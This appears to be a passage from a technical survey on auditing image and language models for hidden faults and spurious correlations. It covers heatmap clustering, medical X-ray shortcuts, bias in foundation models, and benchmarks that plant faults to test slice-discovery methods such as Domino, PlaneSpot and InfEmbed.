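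In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped images by which pixels the model relied on, whereas an atlas groups patches by their activations. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

Their method, spectral relevance analysis, starts with a heatmap for each image. The heatmap divides the model's score for a class among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. To calculate it, the method works backwards from the output. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and received a contribution $z_{ij}$ from neuron $i$ in the layer below, then neuron $i$ gets

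$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

For example, a neuron with relevance 6 that received contributions of 1 and 2 passes back 2 and 4. The process repeats until it reaches the pixels.

The analyst then shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same size and applies spectral clustering. This algorithm links similar heatmaps into a network and divides it into groups with many links within them and few between them. It also produces a sorted list of numbers, called eigenvalues, in which a large jump suggests that the groups are well separated. The analyst examines the groups indicated by such a jump. A t-SNE plot can display the groups, but the clustering doesn't use it, so distortions from flattening the data don't affect which groups are found.

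Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, on the 9,963 photographs in the public dataset PASCAL VOC 2007. Both models recognized horses well. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing this.

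When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older model's "horse" score fell sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse", which directly shows that the model relied on a spurious correlation between the tag and horses.

The researchers had already seen the tag in individual heatmaps before they made the map. Clustering then sorted the horse heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags on upright photographs, and tags on wide ones. This showed that the method could recover a known fault without anyone pointing it out.

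The aeroplane class provides a better test because the map revealed the fault first. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other photographs. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue because their edges were mostly sky. Clustering revealed a group of heatmaps that highlighted the padding, a pattern the researchers had missed when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the type of padding, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed what the map had shown.

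This method suits both faults because each had a fixed place in the picture. A heatmap shows which part of an image the model relies on, but not which feature of that part. If a model recognised horses by their brown coats, its heatmaps would highlight the horse and seem correct. The clustering also depends on position, which is presumably why one tag produced two groups.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method by scoring how cleanly the heatmaps in each class separate into groups, so an auditor can start with the most suspicious classes. But a clean separation doesn't always indicate a fault. Horses with riders also formed their own group, and somebody had to look at the pictures to see that this group, unlike the tags, was harmless.

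### Chest drains and ECG cables

In medicine, the standard example is the pneumothorax model that did well on patients with chest drains and badly on those without. A radiologist in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues spotted the pattern, then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set to measure the difference. About 80% of these patients had a drain. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for patients with drains and 60% of the time for those without.

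The researchers tried clustering only afterwards. They ran k-means on the last-layer activations of the pneumothorax cases, using two, three, four and five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of the resulting pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. These were the two clusters described earlier, which differed sharply in how many images contained drains. An auditor who looked at the images in each cluster might well have noticed the drains, but nobody tested this because the radiologist already knew about them.

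The same procedure failed on MURA, a set of X-rays of the shoulder, arm and hand, although the model's AUC was 0.98 on images with metal hardware, such as screws, and only 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. Comparing the high-error and low-error clusters would have given little sign of this gap, because both features were about as common in one as in the other. Hardware appeared in 29% of the images in the high-error cluster and 26% of those in the low-error one, and joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%.

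*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the chest X-ray labels came from radiology reports without an image-by-image check, and that some images taken after treatment are still labeled positive. Some patients with drains may therefore no longer have had a collapsed lung when they were X-rayed. This makes the exact error rates doubtful, but a model that calls those images positive because of the drain is still relying on the wrong feature.

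In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) inserted a small extra layer before the classifier's output and trained it on the same diagnosis, so that it would keep the information the model needed for its predictions and discard the rest. They then clustered patients by the 128 numbers from this layer, separately for those with and without the disease. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's predicted probability and the correct answer (0 or 1).

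For pneumothorax, the best and worst clusters differed in how many images contained drains. The researchers knew of the drain problem from earlier work, so this was another rediscovery, but they strengthened the evidence for it. The model was more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when the image contained a drain, and this held in two datasets, for men and women, and for patients with and without the disease.

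They also used the drains to explain why such models perform differently on men and women. In CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A model that treats drains as a sign of disease will therefore raise more false alarms among the men. The model's AUC differed significantly between the sexes on the original test data, but not after the researchers equalised the share of men and women with drains. This supports their explanation, although a gap too small for the test to detect could remain. The best and worst clusters also differed in the patients' other illnesses, but the researchers did not examine this difference further.

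Their new finding concerned atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They noticed that images in the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in how often they showed heart monitor (ECG) cables, so they labelled 100 images from each cluster to check.

| Share of X-rays with ECG cables | Best cluster | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Patients without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

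This is what one would expect if the model treated cables as a sign of atelectasis, since cables would then make it more accurate for patients who have the disease and less accurate for those who don't. The clustering also let the researchers label a few hundred images instead of the whole dataset.

Still, the evidence is weaker than for the horse tag. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled the images themselves, and they compared existing images without adding or removing cables. Patients on a heart monitor may be sicker, or may have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and the model could be responding to other effects of these differences in the images instead of the cables. To settle the question, someone would have to edit the cables out and see whether the model's confidence falls. Olesen and colleagues also note that people can see drains and cables, but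 may not be able to see other troublesome features.

### Looking for patient groups

Some researchers colour a map by a recorded characteristic, such as sex or race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) did this with chest X-ray classifiers in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They projected the last-layer activations with PCA and t-SNE and looked for separation between groups of patients.

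In the activation plots for CheXpert, younger patients clustered near the healthy cases, as expected, since disease becomes more common with age. The plots showed no obvious pattern for sex or race. Yet the model was worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, and this remained true on a test set balanced for race, age and disease prevalence. The distribution of the model's outputs was slightly shifted for Black patients, though an auditor who looked only at the activation plots would have missed the difference in performance, which a table of error rates by race reveals.

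The same team later found a clearer pattern in a foundation model, a large pretrained network that other developers build on. Its makers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays and offered access only through an interface that returned its activations. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), Glocker, Jones and colleagues put CheXpert images through this interface and sampled 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each of three racial groups. They applied PCA to the activations and tested whether the groups differed along the main directions.

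The first three directions mainly separated healthy from diseased patients. The researchers compared men with women and each pair of racial groups along each one, for a total of 12 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, ten showed significant differences in the foundation model, compared with four in an ordinary classifier trained on CheXpert.

The researchers then trained three disease classifiers on the foundation model's activations. They measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For recognising X-rays with no disease, performance on women was 6.8% to 7.8% below the average across groups. For pleural effusion, performance on Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below that average. The gaps between groups were substantially larger than in the ordinary classifier, which also performed better overall.

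In this case the map could have warned someone before they built any classifier, and without seeing inside the foundation model. But it could not show which diagnosis would be less accurate, or for which patients. Some separation is also expected, since men's and women's chests look different on an X-ray. Such differences prove little by themselves. In the earlier study, Glocker and colleagues could predict a patient's race about as well from the activations of a network trained only on everyday photographs as from those of their disease classifier.

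The dataset also recorded everyone's sex and race, and the researchers used those labels to measure the performance gaps directly. Colouring a map by known groups may help explain a gap, but it doesn't help find a group that nobody thought to record.

### Mapping neurons instead of images

An auditor can also make a map in which each point is a neuron. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues find the images that activate a neuron most strongly and crop each one to the part responsible. They pass about 30 of these crops through CLIP and average the results, which gives the neuron a position in CLIP's shared space of pictures and words. An auditor can then type "watermark" and get a list of neurons that respond to watermarks. A separate calculation, similar to the one behind the horse heatmaps, estimates how much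 each neuron contributes to a given answer.

The method thus combines an own-model map with an external one. The audited model determines which images belong to each neuron, and CLIP determines what those images have in common, so the map won't separate two things that CLIP can't distinguish.

Dreyer and colleagues examined how ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, recognises an ox. They listed the concepts they expected it to use, such as horns, and matched neurons to them. Some neurons that mattered for the class matched nothing on the list. The images for these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. Setting aside the neurons that matched left a short list for a person to inspect, which is a sensible way to look for surprises among thousands of neurons.

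They then tested the model on artificial images that contained the suspicious cues but no ox. A real ox photograph received a higher "ox" score than an image of only a person, only a palm tree or only a cart more than 98% of the time. For images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the model's five most likely answers for over half of them.

The individual cues looked more alarming on the map than they turned out to be. They mattered mostly in combination, and even then the model usually gave real oxen a higher score. The test also measures only whether scenery can make the model detect an ox that isn't there. In practice, it may matter more whether the model misses an ox in a snowy field.

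The researchers then audited 26 ImageNet classes and found unexpected or background concepts in every one, including snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. If every class produces a warning, an auditor needs a way to decide which warnings matter. The ox experiment suggests that a neuron's estimated contribution is not enough to decide this, and testing every cue with artificial images would take a lot of work.

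The map also showed possible gaps in what the model had learned. No neuron matched Angus or Hereford, two common breeds of cattle, and Dreyer and colleagues propose adding training data for such cases. However, the network could represent a breed with a combination of neurons, which a search through single neurons would miss.

Their medical example is a model that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. The researchers listed signs that dermatologists use, such as an irregular border, and misleading cues known from earlier studies, such as plasters, rulers and reddened skin. The map contained neurons for all three cues. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", while rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". Because the researchers had listed these cues in advance, they were searching for known problems.

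One attempted fix removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the model's last hidden layer, chosen because they appeared tied to misleading cues. This slightly improved accuracy on images without such cues, but the model remained almost as sensitive to the cues as before. Adding a red tint still cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. The cues found on the map were real, but much of the model's processing of them had not been located. Only retraining, with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints added to the training images, greatly reduced the problem.

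The direction of the error is also odd. If the model treats red skin as evidence against melanoma, a red tint should make it more likely to classify non-melanoma images correctly. Perhaps the model responds differently to an artificial tint than to naturally red skin, or perhaps neurons outside the 40 respond to redness in the opposite way. An auditor who had trusted the map would have predicted the wrong kind of mistake.

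### "I hope it is correct"

The clearest language-model case began with training data. Tulu 3 is an openly documented model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on example prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues recorded which dictionary features were active in each prompt and each response for 10,000 of these examples. They used activations from their larger reader model, so the result was an external-embedding map of Tulu's training data and not of Tulu itself.

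They then looked for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often. If $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares of examples that contain each feature, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both, their measure is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

It is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if each feature appears in 2% of the examples and they appear together in 1%, the value is about 0.7. Many pairs with high values are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers favoured pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

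One surprising link was between mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts and "hope" in the responses. The examples behind it were mathematics problems whose answers included the words "I hope it is correct". Tulu's developers had used another language model to write these answers and told it to include the phrase. It is unclear whether they meant Tulu to learn the phrase.

To find out if it had, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied five features of the original ones. Tulu did use the phrase, and did so more when a problem had several parts and mentioned a character than when it had a single part and no character. The same features could also trigger the phrase in programming questions, where it made even less sense. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

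The map led the researchers to a hypothesis that few testers would have thought of, and a behavioural test with new prompts then showed that Tulu had learned the habit and what triggered it. The researchers had also asked a language model to read the data and list unexpected correlations, but it missed this one.

The fault is minor, though, and unusually easy to spot once someone looks. It is one fixed phrase, so a program that counted repeated sentences in the responses might also have found it. A habit whose wording varied across Tulu's responses would be a harder test of the method. The method also started from the training data, so an outside auditor with access only to the finished model could not use it.

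### Counting the hits but not the misses

These cases show that maps can lead people to real faults, but not how often, because researchers rarely publish maps on which they saw nothing of interest. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and Carter and colleagues describe three surprising ones. Readers don't know how many other pairs the researchers examined, or how many promising patches failed.

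The published misses are therefore valuable. They include the X-rays of limbs, the plots that concealed a racial gap, and a miss in a test by Jiang and colleagues, who hid ten artificial texts with odd correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The 65,536-feature dictionary from the Tulu study recovered the correlations. A dictionary of about 16,000 features for a smaller model recovered none, probably because it often lacked the necessary features. For instance, none of its feature labels mentioned Croatian. An auditor with only the smaller dictionary would have had no indication that anything was missing.

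Success stories also favour faults that involve objects people can recognise and name, such as tags, drains, cables and noodles. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* grouped X-rays by how their detail was distributed between coarse shading and fine texture. A classifier's performance varied between these groups up to nearly twice as much as between random groups with the same sizes and shares of sick patients. Such differences in sharpness or noise may affect many patients, but nobody would spot them by looking for a strange object in a cluster.

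Researchers could help by publishing every map they make and every lead that comes to nothing, but readers still wouldn't know how many faults the maps missed.

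## Controlled tests on image models with planted faults

When researchers plant faults in a model, they can run a search method on it and count how many of the faults the method finds and how many it misses. Most of these tests evaluate slice discovery methods, which cluster the same activations or embeddings that a map would display but use an algorithm instead of a person to pick out the suspicious groups. Whether people describe those groups correctly is a separate question.

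### How to plant a fault

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark in which a program draws simple pictures and a network learns to tell whether each picture contains a square. The pictures can also contain rectangles, circles and text. Six to eight features vary in each dataset, such as the colour of the square or the texture of the background. To plant a fault, the researchers pick a combination of features, such as striped orange squares with text on a speckled background, and give every training picture with that combination the wrong label. The trained networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary pictures and almost always wrong on the planted combinations. Because the program draws every picture from a known list of features, the researchers could check that the networks had no other faults.

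Gentler methods often failed to produce a fault. Mislabelling half of the chosen pictures produced one in 36 of 50 trials, and mislabelling 30% did so in 5. Leaving the combination out of the training data created a coverage gap but never a fault, because the networks handled new combinations of familiar shapes well.

Eyuboglu and colleagues started from real data instead: everyday photographs, celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity (EEG). They planted faults in three ways:

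- making a group rare, at 1% to 10% of its class
- creating a correlation between the label and some other attribute
- giving wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a group

They kept a trained model only if its accuracy on the chosen group was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. Since a model trained on real data may have other faults, they also simulated models by generating predictions with extra errors in the chosen group and random errors everywhere else.

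### Scoring the search

A search method returns groups of images $G_1, \dots, G_K$, and the researchers compare them with the true faults $T_1, \dots, T_M$. In SpotCheck, the precision of a group is the share of its images that lie inside a given fault:

$$P(G_k, T_m) = \frac{|G_k \cap T_m|}{|G_k|}$$

A group belongs to a fault if its precision is at least $\lambda_p$. The coverage of a fault is the share of its images that appear in any of the groups belonging to it:

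$$C(T_m) = \frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{k:\,P(G_k,T_m)\ge\lambda_p} G_k\right) \cap T_m\right|}{|T_m|}$$

The method has found the fault if the coverage is at least $\lambda_r$. The discovery rate and false discovery rate are then

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{\#\{m : C(T_m) \ge \lambda_r\}}{M}, \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = \frac{\#\{k : \max_m P(G_k,T_m) < \lambda_p\}}{K}$$

Suppose a fault contains 200 images and both thresholds are 0.8. One group has 120 images, 110 of them from the fault, and another has 60 images, 54 of them from the fault. Both groups have precision above 0.8, so they belong to the fault. If they don't overlap, they cover 164 of its 200 images, or 82%, so the method has found it. A third group has 50 images, 30 of them from the fault. Its precision is 0.6, so it counts as a false discovery, even though it would give a careful reader a roughly correct idea of the fault.

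Most other benchmarks use precision-at-10. For each planted fault, researchers take the reported group that matches it best and count how many of the group's ten most typical images belong to the fault. This measure is easy to compute on real data, but it doesn't show how much of the fault the group covers, and it doesn't penalize a method for reporting dozens of useless groups alongside the good one.

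### The search algorithms

GEORGE, a method from 2020, takes the audited model's activations, usually projects them onto one or two dimensions with UMAP, and clusters the images of each class separately. Clustering all the images together would tend to recover the classes, because a classifier's last layer mostly distinguishes one class from another. GEORGE uses a Gaussian mixture model, which works like k-means except that each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud with its own width, and an image can belong partly to several clusters.

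Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, replaces the activations with embeddings from a model such as CLIP and adds information about errors. For image $i$, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the audited model's prediction. Domino looks for groups $S_j$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

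The factor $P(z_i \mid S_j)$ is high when an image looks like the rest of its group. The next two factors are high when the group shares one true label and one prediction, for example when most of its images show an empty sky that the model took for a bird. The number $\gamma$ sets how much these two factors count, so the method clusters by appearance alone when $\gamma$ is zero and only by type of mistake when it is very high.

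Domino names a group by averaging the group's embeddings, subtracting the average embedding for its most common class, and finding the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the result. If the most common class is birds, for example, the subtraction removes what all birds have in common and leaves what is distinctive about this group.

PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to reading a picture. It uses scvis, a relative of t-SNE, to give each image of a class a position $(u_i, v_i)$ on a flat map of the audited model's activations. It then adds the model's confidence in the correct class, $c_i$, as a third coordinate with weight $w$:

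$$r_i = (u_i,\; v_i,\; w\,c_i)$$

A Gaussian mixture model clusters these points. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so that large clusters with high error rates come first.

Adding the confidence coordinate increased the share of faults PlaneSpot found in the 20 tuning trials from 57% ($w = 0$) to 95% ($w = 0.025$). Without it, PlaneSpot still ranked clusters by their errors, but the errors did not affect the clusters' borders.

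PlaneSpot's success also complicates the advice to cluster the full activations and use a flat map only for display. In a separate set of 50 trials, PlaneSpot found 85% of the faults using two dimensions and 53% using sixteen. It found 86% with t-SNE and 70% with two-dimensional PCA. Clustering is easier in fewer dimensions, and in these tests that seems to have outweighed the distortion from flattening. In the main results, though, PlaneSpot had a smaller advantage over methods that skip the flat map.

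### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each made up of a dataset, a model and one or more planted groups. They report that it accurately identified the planted groups in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. It failed in the rest, even though it had the correct label for every image it searched. The researchers warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security.

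The improvement was mostly in finding rare and mislabelled groups. On photographs, Domino's mixture model found these groups with an average precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method, when both used CLIP embeddings. For correlations, it did worse than a baseline that sorts images by true and predicted label, without clustering. If a model has learned to associate birds with sky, its false alarms will mostly be pictures of sky without birds. An auditor can find these by looking through the false alarms, so a map may add little.

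On photographs, Domino ranked the name of the planted group or a synonym first among thousands of candidate phrases for 35% of rare groups, 41% of correlations and 39% of mislabelled groups, and in the top ten about half the time.

### SpotCheck's results

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot and Domino with two other methods, Spotlight and Barlow. Spotlight searches the audited model's activations for dense regions where the model's errors are large. Barlow fits a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about individual features) to the activations of a separate network trained to withstand small changes to its input. Each method could report up to ten groups.

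The researchers ran the methods on 100 synthetic datasets with one to three faults each, and then on photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. For the photographs, the models learned to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted faults were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 because the task was harder.

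| Method | Representation | Faults found, synthetic | False discoveries, synthetic | Faults found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Audited model | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | Audited model | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | Another image model | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The best method missed about one fault in eight on drawings of coloured shapes and about half on photographs, even with easier scoring. These faults were also severe, since the researchers kept a COCO model only if the share of objects it detected was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted group than outside it.

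The low false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The researchers counted false groups only as far down each list as they needed to go to find the faults, and they left out trials in which a method found nothing. They did this because they had deliberately asked for more groups than there were faults. But an auditor doesn't know how many faults there are or where to stop reading, and would probably investigate some of the useless groups at the end of the list.

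Nobody could calculate a false discovery rate for the photographs, because there was no complete list of the models' faults. If a method reports a group of dark, blurry photographs of dogs, the group may be meaningless or may reflect a real weakness that nobody planted. To settle such cases, researchers would have to check the model's performance on every coherent group of images in the dataset, which isn't practical.

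### What makes a fault harder to find

Every method found a smaller share of the faults when a model had more of them. Plumb and colleagues traced many of the failures to a method merging two or more faults into one group. For PlaneSpot, 57% of the images in the faults it missed were in merged groups. In eight of the ten trials where merging was worst, the researchers could easily see the faults as separate clusters on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map. The clustering algorithm had joined them, so a person looking at the map might have done better. Earlier benchmarks had mostly planted one fault per model, which made the methods look better than they would on a model with several.

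Every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding narrowly defined faults. Each extra feature in a fault's definition roughly halves the number of pictures it covers, so a fault defined by seven features covers far fewer than one defined by five. On photographs, all four methods did worse on narrow groups such as "elephants with people" than on broader ones such as "zebras".

All the methods struggled when the fault depended on relative position, in this case whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The networks had learned these faults as thoroughly as the others, so the difficulty was in finding them.

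A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In the tuning trials, Spotlight found 88% of the faults when its minimum group size was set to 0.01 or 0.02, but only 49% at 0.005 and 48% at 0.04. How well it found broad and narrow faults also differed between 0.01 and 0.02, so one value may not suit a model that has both. The researchers chose the settings by checking them against known faults, which an auditor can't do. On COCO they reused the settings from the synthetic pictures, which probably lowered the scores.

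### The audited model's activations or another model's

Results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict on which representation to search. With trained models and photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that precision-at-10 was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP embeddings than with the audited model's activations. In SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues ran Domino's algorithm on the audited model's activations instead of CLIP embeddings, and its discovery rate rose from 64% to 80%.

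The type of image partly explains this. CLIP was trained on photographs and captions from the web, which include few images like striped squares on speckled backgrounds. This fits the COCO results, where Domino overtook Spotlight. However, on photographs with trained models, an ordinary image network trained without captions did just as well as CLIP, so Domino didn't need an embedding learned from both images and captions.

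In Domino's benchmark, the gap between CLIP and the audited model's activations also depended on the type of fault. It was much smaller for correlations, and on chest X-rays the two found them about equally well. A model has to represent a cue it relies on, but it may not represent what distinguishes a rare group.

SpotCheck's way of planting faults probably favours the audited model's activations for the same reason. A network must learn to tell striped orange squares with text from other images in order to get them wrong and nearly everything else right. A model that does badly on night-time photographs because it saw few of them doesn't have to learn such a distinction. SpotCheck is therefore weak evidence that own-model maps reveal ordinary hidden subpopulations.

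An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect has good reason to search both representations. An outside auditor may be limited to Domino, because PlaneSpot and Spotlight need access to the model's activations, while Domino needs only its predictions.

### Explaining one input at a time

Before maps of many inputs, people usually looked for a misleading cue by asking for an explanation of a single prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when nobody knows what the cue is. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

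To confirm that a model relied on the cue $c$, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class $j$ and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big)$$

They called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the important pixels, TCAV, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes and examined images that contained them, all three could reveal the problem. Heatmaps and TCAV worked poorly on the blur even then. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that did not use it.

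The researchers assumed that a user who didn't know the cue would be looking at ordinary images without it. They compared explanations of these images from faulty and sound models, and concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed the fault. This is expected for heatmaps, which can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed model for use. Among people who had not heard about possible cues, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations, which showed more doubt but not rejection. Even among those told about the cues, only TCAV users rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2.

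Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) soon replied with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the explanations contain the information but people can't see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple images of shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing would score about 50%.

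On one dataset, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heatmaps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images. On another, it was almost perfect with heatmaps, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Learning a shortcut for one class had apparently changed how the network handled the others.

Earlier measurements by Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this. For models with the hospital tag, three of their four methods produced heatmaps of ordinary bone X-rays that were only weakly similar between faulty and sound models, by their own rule of thumb. But two sound models might differ as much, and a person examining one model has nothing to compare it with. The classifier solved this by learning from many models, which is also why the reply doesn't help much in an audit. Each classifier's training set included 70 models with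 the cue it was supposed to detect, and someone who could build that set would already know what to look for.

Maps avoid one of these difficulties, which is that an auditor who examines explanations one at a time has to choose an image that contains the cue. A map of thousands of images will include the cue if the data do. Adebayo and colleagues did not test whether that is enough to detect the fault.

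### Grouping images by what caused the error

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, came closer to testing it. Their method, InfEmbed, groups test images whose predictions depend on the training data in similar ways. It starts with an estimate of how much the loss on a test image $z$, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, would change if the developers removed a training image $z'$ and retrained the model:

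$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ describes how the loss curves around their current values. Calculating this for every training image would give each test image a list of numbers as long as the training set. InfEmbed compresses each list, usually to 100 numbers, and runs k-means on the compressed lists.

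A simplified case shows what this clustering responds to. If only the last layer counts, and $H$ is left out, the similarity between two test images is

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \; x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are their last-layer activations, $y$ and $y'$ their true labels and $p$ and $p'$ the probabilities that the model gave each class. Two images are similar if the model represents them alike and also makes the same kind of mistake on them. Domino and PlaneSpot combine the same two ingredients, but they need a weight to balance them and InfEmbed doesn't.

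On Domino's benchmark with trained models, InfEmbed raised the average precision-at-10 for rare groups in photographs from 0.40 to 0.65. It beat Domino on every combination of data and fault except mislabelled EEG recordings. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, it found 91% of the faults, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 15%, compared with PlaneSpot's 7%. The 91% has a stated uncertainty of 9 percentage points, so the higher detection rate may be due to chance.

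The researchers then planted a tag, stripes or a blur in bone X-rays, much as in the earlier study, but only in the training images of one class, mid-puberty. For each cue, InfEmbed's worst group of clean test images consisted of mid-puberty X-rays, and about 80% of the training images most responsible for the errors contained the cue. This is limited evidence that InfEmbed succeeds where single explanations had failed, including for the blur, because the models were failing on a whole class, which an ordinary table of accuracy by class would also have shown. And since every mid-puberty training image carried the cue, the list of responsible images pointed to the class as much as to the cue. A person would still have to look at those images and notice what they had in common, which is easier for a tag than for a blur.

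InfEmbed also needs the training data and the model's gradients, so it suits developers better than outside auditors. Wang and colleagues note that it can find only the kinds of error that occur in the test data.

### Searching through named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) searches a space whose dimensions already have names. It uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of concepts, such as "black wing" or "water background", and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE takes only the images the model got wrong and selects the concepts that most affect its choice of class on them. It clusters the images by the model's scores for those concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

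On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, CB-SLICE reached a precision-at-10 of 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino, 0.18 for GEORGE and zero for Spotlight on the same model. The gap was smaller on photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, where CB-SLICE reached 0.91, Domino 0.86 and GEORGE 0.84.

CB-SLICE had a large advantage in these tests because its list of concepts included the background in Waterbirds and the equivalent cue in the other datasets. An auditor with background labels could simply compare error rates on land and water. CB-SLICE's more interesting findings went beyond the planted faults. When the task was adding two handwritten digits, it found a group of images in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. In Waterbirds, it linked some errors to the model misjudging a bird's size. The background alone did not explain the failures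 there, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. Both findings required digits and sizes to be labelled in advance.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the datasets have the same name. For an ordinary network on Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues report a score of 0.53 for Domino, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 1.00 in *GH-ESD*. One possible reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched data in which the unusual combinations were as rare as in training, while the standard validation set contains many more of them. An auditor is likely to face the harder case, in which these combinations are rare.

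### Planted faults and natural ones

Developers rarely mislabel every image in a group, and Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether faults planted this way differ from natural ones. They caution against using their discovery rates to estimate how well a method would work on more realistic data.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones. They ran five models on about 12,000 public images and collected the mistakes. Four of the models were object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and the fifth outlined objects. Three computer vision researchers sorted the detectors' mistakes into 21 groups, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to groups.

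FACTS, a method that clusters embeddings, had a precision-at-10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds but only 0.28 on this benchmark. Part of the drop may come from adapting a method designed for whole images to a task about individual objects. Still, a perfect score on one large planted correlation is weak evidence that a method will handle a couple of dozen overlapping, natural ones. This benchmark is also tidier than an audit would be, because the researchers replaced every error outside the chosen groups with the correct answer.

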